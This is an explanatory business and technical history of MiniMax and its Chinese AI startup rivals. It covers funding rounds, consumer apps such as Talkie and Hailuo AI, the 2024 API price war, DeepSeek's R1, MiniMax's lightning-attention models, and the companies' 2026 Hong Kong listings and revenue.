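# MiniMax and its rivals among China's AI startups: Zhipu, Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek

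## The six AI tigers and MiniMax's early bet on consumer apps abroad, 2021 to 2024

MiniMax is a Shanghai company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) models for text, video, speech and music. It earns money from its own apps and from other businesses that pay to use its models. The press counts it among China's six "AI tigers", startups that set out to build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that can support many products. The other five are Zhipu (which now trades as Z.ai), Moonshot AI, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. The six compete with one another, with DeepSeek (a startup outside the group), and with far larger internet companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. MiniMax and Zhipu were the first of the six to list their shares, both in Hong Kong in January 2026.

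In its early years, MiniMax made the unusual choice to seek customers abroad who wanted entertainment. Zhipu, by contrast, sold to Chinese institutions, and Moonshot sought Chinese chatbot users.

### The tigers, and why DeepSeek is not one

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off a rush in China to build large models. Developers there had released more than 300 by the end of 2023, in what the media called the "Hundred-Model Battle", according to TechNode (2025). Investors soon picked favourites, which became known as "AI tigers". At first there were four. Jiang, in *China's 4 new 'AI tigers'*, listed Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, and contrasted them with four older "AI dragons" such as SenseTime, which worked mostly on facial and image recognition. ITIF (2024), an American technology-policy think tank, profiled five tigers, leaving out StepFun. A month later Liu (2025),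 in the magazine Caixin Weekly, named the six that became the standard list, under the Chinese name "six little tigers of large models", though The Wire China (2025) still counted seven that July. The only criterion these lists share is a valuation above $1 billion, so the label is a better guide to investors' enthusiasm than to the quality of the firms' models.

This is why DeepSeek is not among the six. Liang Wenfeng started the Hangzhou company with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. *China's Six AI Tigers* (Chow, 2026) explains that the tigers had similar venture investors and similar plans to make money, whereas DeepSeek was a research-oriented offshoot of a hedge fund. Because DeepSeek raised no outside money, it also had no valuation for journalists to report. It released its models with open weights, meaning that it published the numbers the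 models learned in training so that anyone with enough hardware could run and adapt them. MiniMax did not do the same until January 2025, the month DeepSeek's R1 model overshadowed all six tigers.

Zhipu is the oldest of the six. It grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, with Tang Jie and the chief executive, Zhang Peng, as its leading figures, and had nearly 1,000 employees by the end of 2024 (Liu and Han, 2025, *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI*). Tencent and the delivery company Meituan are long-term backers, and Alibaba joined a round in 2023 (Lin, 2026, *After tech giants, a new cohort of "AI tigers" finds footing*). Zhipu's main business was installing models on customers' own machines, known as on-premise deployment.

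Yang Zhilin's Moonshot AI, also in Beijing, launched the chatbot Kimi for the Chinese public in late 2023. Alibaba became Moonshot's most important outside investor early the next year.

Jiang Daxin, a Microsoft veteran, founded StepFun in Shanghai. Tencent and Shanghai state funds backed it, and it concentrated on multimodal models, which handle images, sound and video as well as text. Jiang was in no hurry to sell products. He told Liu and Han that the first commercial ecosystem for large models was still a year or two off, and that he planned to follow about six months behind OpenAI.

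Wang Xiaochuan's Baichuan raised 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) in July 2024 from investors including Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and several government funds. It served finance and education companies, then focused on medicine and built a pediatric model with Beijing Children's Hospital.

Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google in China, founded 01.AI in March 2023 with support from his venture firm, Sinovation Ventures. The startup also sold to companies, and one of its products replaced the human hosts of shopping livestreams with AI-generated ones. A co-founder said this cut the cost of a stream by 90%. By January 2026, both 01.AI and Baichuan were struggling for funds.

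### MiniMax's start

Yan Junjie, born in 1989, was a vice president at SenseTime, one of the image-recognition "dragons". In 2019 OpenAI's bots beat the world's best players at Dota 2, a video game he plays. He began to follow OpenAI's work, and has cited the episode as one reason he moved from images to language. In December 2021 he founded MiniMax with a group that included Yun Yeyi and Zhou Yucong. The core team came from SenseTime. The company is named after the minimax algorithm, a rule for choosing the move whose worst outcome does the least damage.

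MiniMax's first funding also came through gaming. Yan knew Cai Haoyu, a co-founder of miHoYo, the studio behind *Genshin Impact*, through their shared hobby, and miHoYo became one of the earliest backers. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* also names the investment firms IDG, Yunqi Capital, GL Ventures and Future Capital as early investors. The first round closed that same December, raising $31 million at a valuation of $200 million, four months before MiniMax had a text model even for internal use. miHoYo later became a customer too, and its co-founder Liu Wei joined MiniMax's board in 2023.

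Tencent invested in MiniMax in 2023. In March 2024 Alibaba led a round of about $600 million that valued the company at roughly $2.5 billion. MiniMax raised more in that round than in all its earlier rounds combined.

By then MiniMax had begun to change how it built its models. In January 2024 it launched abab 6, a text model with a mixture-of-experts design. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often only parts of words, and each token takes computing time. A mixture-of-experts model consists of many sub-networks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. It can therefore hold a very large number of parameters but use only a fraction of them, the active parameters, for each token. This saves computing time, which matters most to a company whose users chat for hours and mostly pay nothing.

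### Talkie, Xingye and Hailuo AI

MiniMax's first product, Glow, came out in China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Users invented characters and talked with them. The model behind it had 30 billion parameters and many faults; for example, it often misread ellipses. Engineers patched these faults in the app's interface because "the model itself wasn't that smart yet," as one said in KrASIA's *Talkie's global traction puts MiniMax in AI's top tier, but risks loom*. Nearly 5 million people had signed up by February 2023. In March, Glow disappeared from Chinese app stores. The authorities never gave a reason, but a MiniMax product manager said that 80% of Glow's users had made borderline or explicit sexual content with their characters.

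The company relaunched the idea as two apps, Talkie for foreign markets in June 2023 and Xingye for China that September. In both, the user picks or designs a character and chats with it, and the app adapts to what the user has told it. After one Talkie manager mentioned wanting to see Iceland, the character asked in a later chat about holidays whether the trip had happened. The apps also have mobile-game features, including "gacha" draws, in which players pay for a random card of a character. A product manager at a larger technology company described Talkie to KrASIA as "a companion game" in which AI only made the companionship more engaging.

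Talkie and Xingye make money in three ways, according to the prospectus for MiniMax's Hong Kong listing. Members pay in advance for premium features, anyone can buy credits to spend on virtual items, and advertisers pay when a user views or clicks on an advertisement. KrASIA believed that Talkie relied mainly on subscriptions and purchases, but MiniMax later disclosed that advertising brought in $14.6 million of the two apps' $19.5 million revenue in 2024.

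MiniMax first used the name Hailuo AI for a general assistant for the Chinese market, which lost users to Kimi and to ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. In August 2024 it launched a video generator under the same name, which makes clips from a written description or a picture. The generator carries no advertising and charges users through subscriptions and prepaid credits.

Alongside its apps, MiniMax sold access to its models through an API, which lets a developer's software send requests to a model and receive the answers. Customers pay by the token. The first signed up in May 2023, and API and other business customers brought in 78% of that year's very small revenue. The apps overtook them in 2024, with 71% of revenue.

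### Why abroad, and what critics made of it

Yan's own explanation, in May 2024, was that many foreign markets offered "more free competition", as reported in The Star's *Chinese AI social media apps see demand rise in overseas markets* (2024). The phrase covers several difficulties at home, including competition from ByteDance, which could steer the audience of its short-video app Douyin towards its chatbot Doubao at little cost. Doubao overtook Kimi, which had led the Chinese chatbot market, and had 42 million monthly users by September 2024. A startup that wanted subscription fees had to charge people who already had a capable free chatbot on their phones. Even large companies found this hard. Baidu, the search company, charged 59.90 yuan ($8.32) a month for its best chatbot, Fortune (2024) reported, and Doubao had already passed Baidu's bot in monthly users on iPhones.

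Regulation also constrained Xingye, which needed a strict filter for sensitive language to get a licence. When frustrated users swore at a character, it told them to "stay positive". Xingye struggled to make a profit, while Talkie ranked among the top six entertainment apps in Apple's American store from late May 2024.

The evidence is weaker for the belief that foreigners would pay for subscriptions. A Talkie manager claimed that 80% of users who stayed for a week went on to pay. That is hard to reconcile with the prospectus figures for 2024, when about 585,000 people paid anything for Talkie or Xingye and the apps averaged 14.7 million users a month. MiniMax made money from its foreign audience that year mostly through advertising. Hailuo AI is better evidence for the belief, since subscriptions made up more than three-quarters of its income, but it had been on sale for only a few months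 and took in just $2.3 million.

Critics at the time, including some of MiniMax's own staff, thought the company relied too heavily on one app. "Talkie is MiniMax's heartbeat," an employee on the Hailuo AI team told KrASIA, calling the dependence risky. Attempts to repeat the success had failed, as Xingye disappointed and companion features did little for Hailuo AI. The American government was a second concern. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese AI apps might face the kind of scrutiny that TikTok had, and MiniMax's leaders were already keeping Talkie's American presence quiet for fear of a ban. The third concern was what people did in the app. Talkie's core users were young, according to Osawa's *A Booming Competitor to Character.AI Plots Its Next Move*, and companion apps attract sexual content wherever rules are loose. MiniMax tightened Talkie's controls, and a product manager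 argued that users who came for such material seldom stayed.

The critics, if anything, overestimated MiniMax's revenue. Press reports in late 2024 expected about $70 million for the year, but MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* puts the audited figure at $30.5 million. Liu and Han had used the same $70 million as annualized recurring revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a year, and confusion between the two measures may explain part of the gap. MiniMax had a real audience abroad, but it was paying to attract much of it. Its accounts show that it spent $87.0 million on selling and distribution in 2024, nearly three times its revenue, a cost that hardly came up in the debate.

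### The price war of 2024

In China, meanwhile, the price of using a model through an API collapsed within about two weeks. Accounts differ on who began it. Caixin (2024) blames ByteDance, which put a very low price on its Doubao model in mid-May. But Yicai Global's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* traces the cuts back to 6 May and names DeepSeek's owner High-Flyer and Zhipu ahead of ByteDance. Both can be right: small developers moved first, and the giants followed only once one of their own had joined in. KrASIA and Yicai Global recorded these steps:

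| Company | Change in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | Doubao at 0.8 yuan (11 US cents) per million tokens |
| Alibaba | Qwen-Long cut from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan per million tokens |
| Baidu | Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite made free, four hours after Alibaba's cut |
| Tencent | Hunyuan-Lite made free; Hunyuan-Pro cut by 70% |
| iFlytek | Spark Lite made free; its best model still 21 yuan per million tokens |

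Most of the free models were the smaller ones, and iFlytek's best model still cost about forty times Alibaba's new price. But Alibaba's Qwen-Long was a flagship model, and developers could now use it for one yuan per two million input tokens.

The giants could afford this because models were not their main product. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent rent out computing power, and a developer drawn by a cheap model may also pay for servers and storage. ByteDance has income from advertising. None of them was making much from AI itself, as Caixin pointed out, but they could wait. A startup's main product was often access to its model. An industry source told Liu and Han that a foundation model needs retraining every three months to stay competitive, at around 300 million yuan a time. On that estimate, the 3 billion yuan that Zhipu raised in December 2024 would cover two and a half years of retraining,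 with no money left for other expenses.

Lower prices brought more use. Daily traffic on Doubao's model rose about 33-fold, from 120 billion tokens in May to 4 trillion by mid-December. But ByteDance had set its price 99% below the industry's norm, and at that discount use must grow a hundredfold to bring in the same revenue. A startup also has to pay for the computing behind each extra token, often to a competitor. By Lin's account, MiniMax bought $54.9 million of services in the first nine months of 2025 from Alibaba, a shareholder that had also undercut the price of its API.

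MiniMax had little room to cut prices. Its cost of sales, nearly all of it computing, was 125% of revenue in 2023 and 88% in 2024. Its foreign apps partly protected it, since prices set in Beijing or Hangzhou did not affect what advertisers paid to reach Talkie users in the United States, and 70% of its 2024 revenue came from outside mainland China. Yan's stated aim around the turn of the year was still modest. He wanted each line of business to break even first, excluding research costs.

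## DeepSeek's breakthrough and the narrowing of the field, 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a free-to-download model that solved mathematics and programming problems about as well as OpenAI's o1. By the end of that year only four of the six tigers were still fully committed to foundation models. The other two, 01.AI and Baichuan, had begun to pull back before R1 came out, so its release does not explain their retreat well. DeepSeek's effect is easier to see in the four that stayed.

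### V3 and R1

R1 builds on V3, a general model DeepSeek released in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 outperformed other open models and was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the leading closed models.

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how DeepSeek taught V3 to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training rewards what succeeds. The researchers chose problems with answers that a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek gave this first version, R1-Zero, no examples of how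 to reason, yet its score on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its working, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added written examples and further rounds of training.

The finished R1 model scored 79.8% on AIME against 79.2% for o1, and the two were almost level in competitive programming. R1 did worse on a test of obscure facts, getting 30.1% right against 47.0% for o1, and it also trailed on one of two tests of practical software work.

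The terms of the release mattered as much as the scores. DeepSeek (2025) put R1 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and invited others to train their own models on its output. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens to run the model for customers. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. However, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek Debates* that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, with better results on the few benchmarks Google published. But customers could not download Google's model and run it themselves.

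### What the training cost left out

Much of the excitement was about the cost of training V3. DeepSeek reported that it took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value as investors absorbed the news.

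The number covers only the final training of V3 and, according to the technical report, excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also omits salaries, and it treats the chips as rented, so it does not reflect what DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, had spent on buying them. Patel and colleagues estimated that the two companies had spent well over $500 million on hardware, and put the total cost of their servers at about $1.6 billion. High-Flyer also used the machines for trading and DeepSeek used them for other models, so that total is not the cost of V3 either.

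Some critics went further and suspected DeepSeek of misreporting the cost of the run itself. An analysis by the research group Epoch AI found this implausible. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had at first deliberately withheld how much computing R1's extra training took, because the amount would reveal how many chips the company had. Later in 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of that training at only $294,000, for about 5% of the computing time that V3 had needed. This too is a partial cost. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that it comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model, and it leaves out trial runs on a smaller model.

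In late 2024, the industry estimated that retraining a competitive model cost about 300 million yuan each time. V3's final run cost about 40 million at the same exchange rate. The two figures may not cover the same expenses, but a gap that wide suggests that a startup with good enough engineers could train a strong model for much less than investors had assumed. The work needed to make such a run succeed cost more than the run itself.

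### Why a free model hurt the startups

Before R1, Chinese businesses had few strong models to choose from, because OpenAI's were hard to access from the mainland. Even DeepSeek's researchers had trouble accessing o1, so they took its scores from OpenAI's reports. A startup could therefore charge for a closed model weaker than o1, as long as it was among the best that customers could buy.

R1 took away that position. A customer could now download a better model or rent it from any cloud company that hosted it, and those companies had no research costs to recover. A closed model had to beat R1 by enough to justify its price. Zhipu's on-premise business was especially exposed, since customers could now install R1 on their own machines without paying for a licence. MiniMax was probably less exposed, because R1 offered neither the characters that drew users to Talkie nor the video that drew them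 to Hailuo AI.

Moonshot had been developing a large model, Kimi K2, since late 2024 and planned to release it in mid-2025. When DeepSeek's R1 appeared, Moonshot rushed out an interim model, Kimi K1.5, the same day. KrASIA's *China’s “AI tigers” return to the ring* describes K1.5's reception as underwhelming.

R1 also weakened the case for advertising a chatbot. An advertisement can persuade someone to install a free app, but that user can easily switch when something better appears. Within eleven days of R1's release, DeepSeek's daily traffic had passed that of Claude and Google's Gemini, according to Patel and colleagues. Kimi's monthly users fell from a peak of 36 million in November 2024 to 9.67 million in September 2025, according to Caixin's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). DeepSeek was only partly to blame, since Kimi also faced ByteDance's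 Doubao, which was promoted through ByteDance's own apps and reached 172 million monthly users by December 2025, according to the same article. Startups that bought advertising were competing with companies that could promote a chatbot to the users they already had.

### The retreat of 01.AI and Baichuan

According to Caixin, 01.AI stopped training foundation models in mid-2024, at least six months before R1. It turned to AI products for particular industries, especially gaming and legal services. Baichuan began cutting its spending on base models at the end of 2024 and concentrated on healthcare, where it already had its pediatric model. Neither company joined the other four in the wave of model releases in the summer of 2025.

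01.AI and Baichuan continued as smaller businesses with narrower aims. Their retreat is often called "consolidation", but neither company merged or closed. Baichuan's withdrawal was only partial, since Gul still counted it in November 2026 among the companies that maintain their own models. The number of model makers in China did not fall overall. Xiaomi, whose products include phones, launched its MiMo series in 2025, and the delivery company Meituan built its own model family, LongCat. Users did concentrate on a few large apps, but that was separate from the two startups' retreat.

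Cost seems to explain the retreat better than R1 does. Caixin put the Chinese market for access to hosted models at 1.29 billion yuan (about $184 million) in the first half of 2025, after it had grown more than fivefold in a year. ByteDance had 37.5% of it, which left about 800 million yuan for everyone else, including Alibaba and Baidu. A startup that retrained its model every three months, at 300 million yuan each time, would need 600 million yuan in the same half-year. Startups had other income, such as from Zhipu's installations and MiniMax's apps, but far too little to cover that cost. Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in those six months on revenue of 191 million.

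DeepSeek played some part in the earlier narrowing of the field, because it was among the first to cut prices in the price war of May 2024, shortly before 01.AI withdrew. But the large platforms soon followed, and they could sustain low prices for longer than any startup. Even without R1, 01.AI would have been out of the race and Baichuan would have been on its way out.

R1 may have made their decisions hard to reverse, because it set a standard that a company with a reduced research team could not easily reach. It also unsettled the four companies that stayed, though none of them gave up foundation models in 2025. KrASIA reports internal reshuffles and departures after V3 and R1, and by early July about 41% of staff across the six had marked themselves as open to new jobs on Maimai, a professional networking site. Without a figure from before January, it is hard to tell how much of that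 restlessness was new.

### Moonshot, StepFun and Zhipu open their models

After R1, the four remaining startups changed how they released their work, and KrASIA found that publishing weights and detailed technical papers had become standard practice. An app developer gave the commercial reason: "The first users of a model are always developers." Developers can try an open model for free, and some later pay its maker to run it for them.

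Moonshot changed the most, putting its resources into research. By late 2025, foundation models took up 80% of its effort. In June it released Kimi-Dev-72B, an open model for programming. *MiniMax and Moonshot Intensify AI Race as IPO Pressure Mounts* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that the model solved 60.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software faults, beating DeepSeek's result. Kimi K2 followed in July, with a trillion parameters and open weights. By 28 July it was the sixth most used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies. K2 gave Moonshot a different audience but did not bring back the users Kimi's chatbot had lost. The chatbot still had fewer than 10 million users in September.

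K2 was an unpleasant surprise for Zhipu, which had hoped to lead in programming and in agents, models that carry out a task over many steps using tools. Zhipu had been training GLM-4.5 for the same purpose and learned K2's technical details only on the day it came out. It sped up the last month of training and released GLM-4.5 on 28 July. The new model was a mixture of experts, whereas Zhipu's earlier design used all its parameters for every token. GLM-4.5 came close to K2 in programming and agent work. On Zhipu's own leaderboard, it ranked third among the world's open models, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 ranked ninth. It ranked twentieth on OpenRouter on its first day, which was too early to tell much about demand.

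StepFun avoided this contest. Step-3, which it released openly on 25 July, is a reasoning model that also takes in images, and few other Chinese companies competed in that area. StepFun also supplied models to phone makers such as Honor and OPPO, a type of customer its rivals had mostly overlooked. These deals spared it the cost of attracting users to its own app. Jiang Daxin, who had been in no hurry to sell products in 2024, now set an annual revenue target of 1 billion yuan ($140 million). A state-owned Shanghai investment company led a new funding round soon after Step-3 came out.

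### MiniMax's three models

MiniMax released the weights of MiniMax-01 a few days before R1 appeared, so R1 cannot have prompted the company's move to open weights. MiniMax's technical choices in 2025 also differed from those of its rivals. It tried to reduce the computation needed for long texts by redesigning attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others, but gave up that design within the year.

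| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Layers with ordinary attention | Longest input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | 1 in 8 | 1 million in training, 4 million in use |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | 1 in 8 | 1 million |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | all | 192,000 |

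**How lightning attention works.** In ordinary attention, a model compares every token with all the tokens before it. A text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. *MiniMax-01* (2025) sets out how to avoid this. Each token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the other's value the first one takes in. If the queries, keys and values of a text of *n* tokens form the tables Q, K and V, each with *d* columns, attention is essentially the product

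(QKᵀ)V.

The bracket is a table of *n* × *n* comparisons, and the work grows with *n*²*d*. But the order of multiplication can change without changing the result, which gives

Q(KᵀV).

The bracket is now a table of *d* × *d* numbers, however long the text is, and the work grows with *nd*². In MiniMax-01 *d* is 128, so the second order needs roughly 800 times less work for a text of 100,000 tokens. Ordinary attention cannot use this shortcut because it applies a function called softmax to the comparisons before multiplying by V. MiniMax's method belongs to a family called linear attention, which leaves softmax out.

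Researchers had known the trick for years, but it ran slowly in practice. A language model may use only earlier tokens to predict the next one, so it has to update the small table one token at a time, and graphics chips are fast only when they do many calculations at once. Lightning attention divides the text into blocks. Within each block it compares tokens in the ordinary way, which takes little computation because the block is short, and it uses the small table to carry information from one block to the next.

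That table has a fixed size, so it cannot preserve every detail of a long text. MiniMax kept ordinary attention in every eighth layer, so the total computation still grows faster than the length of the text, but much more slowly than before. The company also sized the model so that one machine with eight chips and 640 gigabytes of memory could handle more than a million tokens. At one byte per parameter, the model's 456 billion parameters leave about 180 gigabytes free for the text.

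MiniMax turned this model into a reasoning model, M1, in a half-million-dollar training run. Efficient attention is more valuable in a reasoning model, which has to process its own long chains of working as well as the user's input. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) calculates that, in theory, M1 needs less than half of R1's computing to write 64,000 tokens and about a quarter to write 100,000. The saving comes from attention alone, because M1 activates more parameters per token than R1, which would be a disadvantage on short answers.

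MiniMax reported that M1's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800 chips and would cost $534,700 at rental prices. Like DeepSeek's figures, this covers only one stage. It excludes the training of MiniMax-Text-01, further training on 7.5 trillion tokens before the reinforcement learning, salaries and failed experiments. DeepSeek later disclosed a cost of $294,000 for R1, little more than half the sum that the press had treated as remarkably low for M1.

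Part of M1's efficiency came from a new training method, CISPO. Existing methods keep training stable by ignoring tokens whose probability has shifted too far in one update. MiniMax's researchers noticed that these were often rare words such as "However" and "Wait", which the model uses when it goes back to check its reasoning. CISPO keeps these tokens but limits their weight. In a test on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, it matched a leading alternative in half as many training steps.

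M1 did about as well as the original R1 or better. It did worse than DeepSeek's May update of R1 in mathematics and programming contests, but was competitive with it in using tools and working with long texts.

M2 went back to ordinary attention, using it in every layer. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives quality as the main reason. The mixed design had seemed as good as ordinary attention on the standard tests of 2024, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, or combining facts from several places in a text. Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, wrote in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the team then built a measure of this weakness and improved the design until the gap seemed to close. They could not be sure that the measure would still predict real performance in a larger model, or that the design had no other hidden faults.

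The second reason was that linear attention was harder to use in practice. It is more sensitive to rounding errors, which had already disrupted M1's reinforcement learning, and the software for running it was less mature. An agent resends its growing text to the model at every step. With ordinary attention, a server can store its earlier work on that text and reuse it, but linear attention lacked ready support for this. Sun estimated that in theory linear attention needs less computation than ordinary attention once the text reaches a few thousand tokens, but MiniMax could not realise that saving without the missing software.

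The published evidence does not fully support the conclusion. MiniMax gave no scores for lightning attention's failures in multi-hop reasoning. Its detailed comparison is with another shortcut, sliding-window attention, in which some layers process only nearby text. With sliding windows, the score on one retrieval test fell from 90 to 72 at 128,000 tokens but did not change at 32,000. On agent tasks, the sliding-window version did worse at fixing software but better at some shorter tasks. The team had also converted a partly trained model to sliding windows, and Sun believed that by then the model had formed long-range patterns that were hard to change. A model that used the windows from the start might have done better.

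M2 instead saves computing by using only eight of its 256 small experts for each token, so only 9.8 billion parameters are active, about a fifth of M1's number. This reduces the computing needed for every token, including those in the short and medium-length requests where lightning attention helped least. In exchange, MiniMax gave up the million-token input that had been M1's chief distinction. Sun presented the decision as provisional and expected more efficient forms of attention to prevail as texts grew longer. According to VentureBeat, MiniMax adopted one for M3, the next series. By December 2025, M2 had gained users among developers abroad, for whom Talkie and Hailuo AI had never been intended.

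## Two stock listings and MiniMax's turn from apps to model access, January to August 2026

Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax followed a day later. Each raised a little over $600 million. Both companies then had to publish regular accounts, which showed in detail how they earned and spent their money. MiniMax still earned two-thirds of its revenue from apps in 2025, but in the first half of 2026 nearly two-thirds came from selling access to its models. Zhipu earned an even larger share of its revenue from model access in the same period.

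### The listings

Zhipu, whose legal name in English was then Knowledge Atlas Technology, offered 37.4 million shares at HK$116.20 each, according to its offering notice, *全球發售*. That comes to HK$4.35 billion, or about $560 million. The business outlet AIX财经's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) puts the net proceeds higher, at about HK$4.9 billion, which suggests that the underwriters also sold the extra shares that such offers usually allow. Zhipu had spent more than 93% of the money by the end of June.

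MiniMax sold its shares at HK$165. Bloomberg's *MiniMax Plans to Price IPO at the Top* (2026) reported that demand was strong enough for the company to plan to close its order book a day early. The sale raised HK$4.8 billion before any extra shares, according to *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO*, a notice from the company's lawyers, Davis Polk. The shares closed their first day at HK$345, more than double the issue price (Caproasia, *China AI Startup MiniMax Hong Kong IPO Share Price Increased +109%*, 2026). MiniMax planned to spend about 90% of the proceeds on research and development (Liao, *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*, 2025).

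MiniMax was not short of money when it listed. According to its prospectus, it had $1.05 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit in September 2025. That would have lasted about three years at the $27.9 million a month it expected to use in 2025. But it did not keep to that pace, and its adjusted loss averaged $49 million a month in the first half of 2026.

MiniMax's adjusted loss is a better guide to its spending than its reported loss, which includes a large non-cash item. Before the listing, investors held preferred shares, which MiniMax had to record as a debt. Whenever the company's valuation rose, the debt rose too, and the increase counted as a loss. These increases made up $1.59 billion of its reported 2025 loss of $1.87 billion. Excluding these increases, share-based pay and listing costs, the adjusted loss was $250.9 million. The preferred shares became ordinary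 shares at the listing, so these losses have almost disappeared from the 2026 accounts.

Zhipu also spent far more on research than it made in sales. Its revenue grew from 57 million yuan in 2022 to 312 million in 2024, according to Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)*, while its research spending grew from 84 million to 2.2 billion yuan.

### A consumer business with foreign customers

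MiniMax divides its revenue between its own apps, which it calls AI-native products, and its open platform, which covers API use, token subscriptions and other services to businesses. In 2023 the company took in $3.5 million, $2.7 million of it from the open platform, and five customers accounted for 60.5% of the total. App revenue then overtook platform revenue and stayed ahead until the end of 2025.

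| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-native products | $21.8m | $53.1m | $21.2m | $42.6m |
| Open platform and enterprise services | $8.7m | $26.0m | $9.2m | $73.9m |
| Total revenue | $30.5m | $79.0m | $30.4m | $116.6m |
| Open platform's share | 28.6% | 32.8% | 30.3% | 63.4% |
| Share from outside mainland China | 69.8% | 73.0% | 71.8% | 60.8% |

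In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo AI, earned $17.5 million, nearly as much as the $18.8 million from Talkie and its Chinese counterpart, Xingye, so the company depended less on Talkie than its critics had feared. About 311,000 people paid for Hailuo AI, spending an average of $56 each, while Talkie and Xingye had 1.39 million paying users, who spent an average of $5. Advertising still supplied most of Talkie and Xingye's revenue.

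Advertising also made MiniMax dependent on a few large buyers. In 2024 a single customer paid it $9.4 million, or 30.9% of revenue. That is more than the whole open platform earned that year, so the customer was almost certainly an advertising intermediary. In the first nine months of 2025 the largest customer's share fell to 14.7%.

MiniMax also spent less on attracting users. Its selling and distribution costs fell from $87.0 million in 2024 to $51.9 million in 2025, while app revenue more than doubled.

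MiniMax's move towards its open platform began before the listing. In the last quarter of 2025, the platform brought in $10.5 million of the company's $25.6 million in revenue, or 41%, up from 29% in the first nine months. The quarterly figures are the full-year accounts minus the nine-month figures in the prospectus. MiniMax released M2, its model for programming and agents, in October. The timing suggests M2 started the change, though one quarter is weak evidence.

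### Revenue in the first half of 2026

MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows revenue almost quadrupling in a year. Open platform revenue grew eightfold and accounted for $64.7 million, or about three-quarters, of the $86.1 million increase. App revenue doubled and accounted for the rest, so MiniMax had not given up on consumers.

Sales outside mainland China more than tripled, from $21.9 million to $70.8 million, and accounted for more than half of the growth in total sales. Their share of the total fell by eleven percentage points because mainland sales grew faster, from $8.6 million to $45.7 million.

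MiniMax's accounts do not list the open platform's foreign revenue separately, but it was at least $28 million. The company earned $70.8 million outside the mainland, and its apps earned only $42.6 million in all markets combined, so the rest must have come from foreign developers and businesses using the platform. That minimum is three times what the platform had earned from all its customers a year earlier. MiniMax's early focus on foreign markets thus extended to a product it had not originally built for them.

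### Why agents use so many tokens

A chatbot usually answers a question in a few turns, but an agent that repairs software has to read the code, look for the fault, edit files, run tests and try again when they fail. Each step may need another call to the model, and each call includes the record of earlier steps. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to that record at each of 50 steps. The finished record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received 2.55 million tokens in total, because it received 2,000 at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on. A task with twice as many steps needs about four times as many tokens. The cost rises less steeply than the token count because servers can reuse earlier work.

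Demand of this kind spread quickly in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own devices. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* says OpenClaw caused a shortage of computing power that began in February. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026) cites official figures showing that China was processing 140 trillion tokens a day by March, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024.

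MiniMax already had suitable models in M2 and its successors, which use few active parameters per token and so keep long tasks cheap. In February it released M2.5, which it said cost $1 an hour to run continuously at 100 tokens a second. MiniMax also said $10,000 would keep four agents running for a year. At $1 an hour they would cost about $35,000, so the $10,000 figure must be based on a slower or cheaper setting. Even at the hourly rate, a business could now run an agent all day for less than an hour of a programmer's time costs. Daily token use of the M2 series in February was more than six times December's level.

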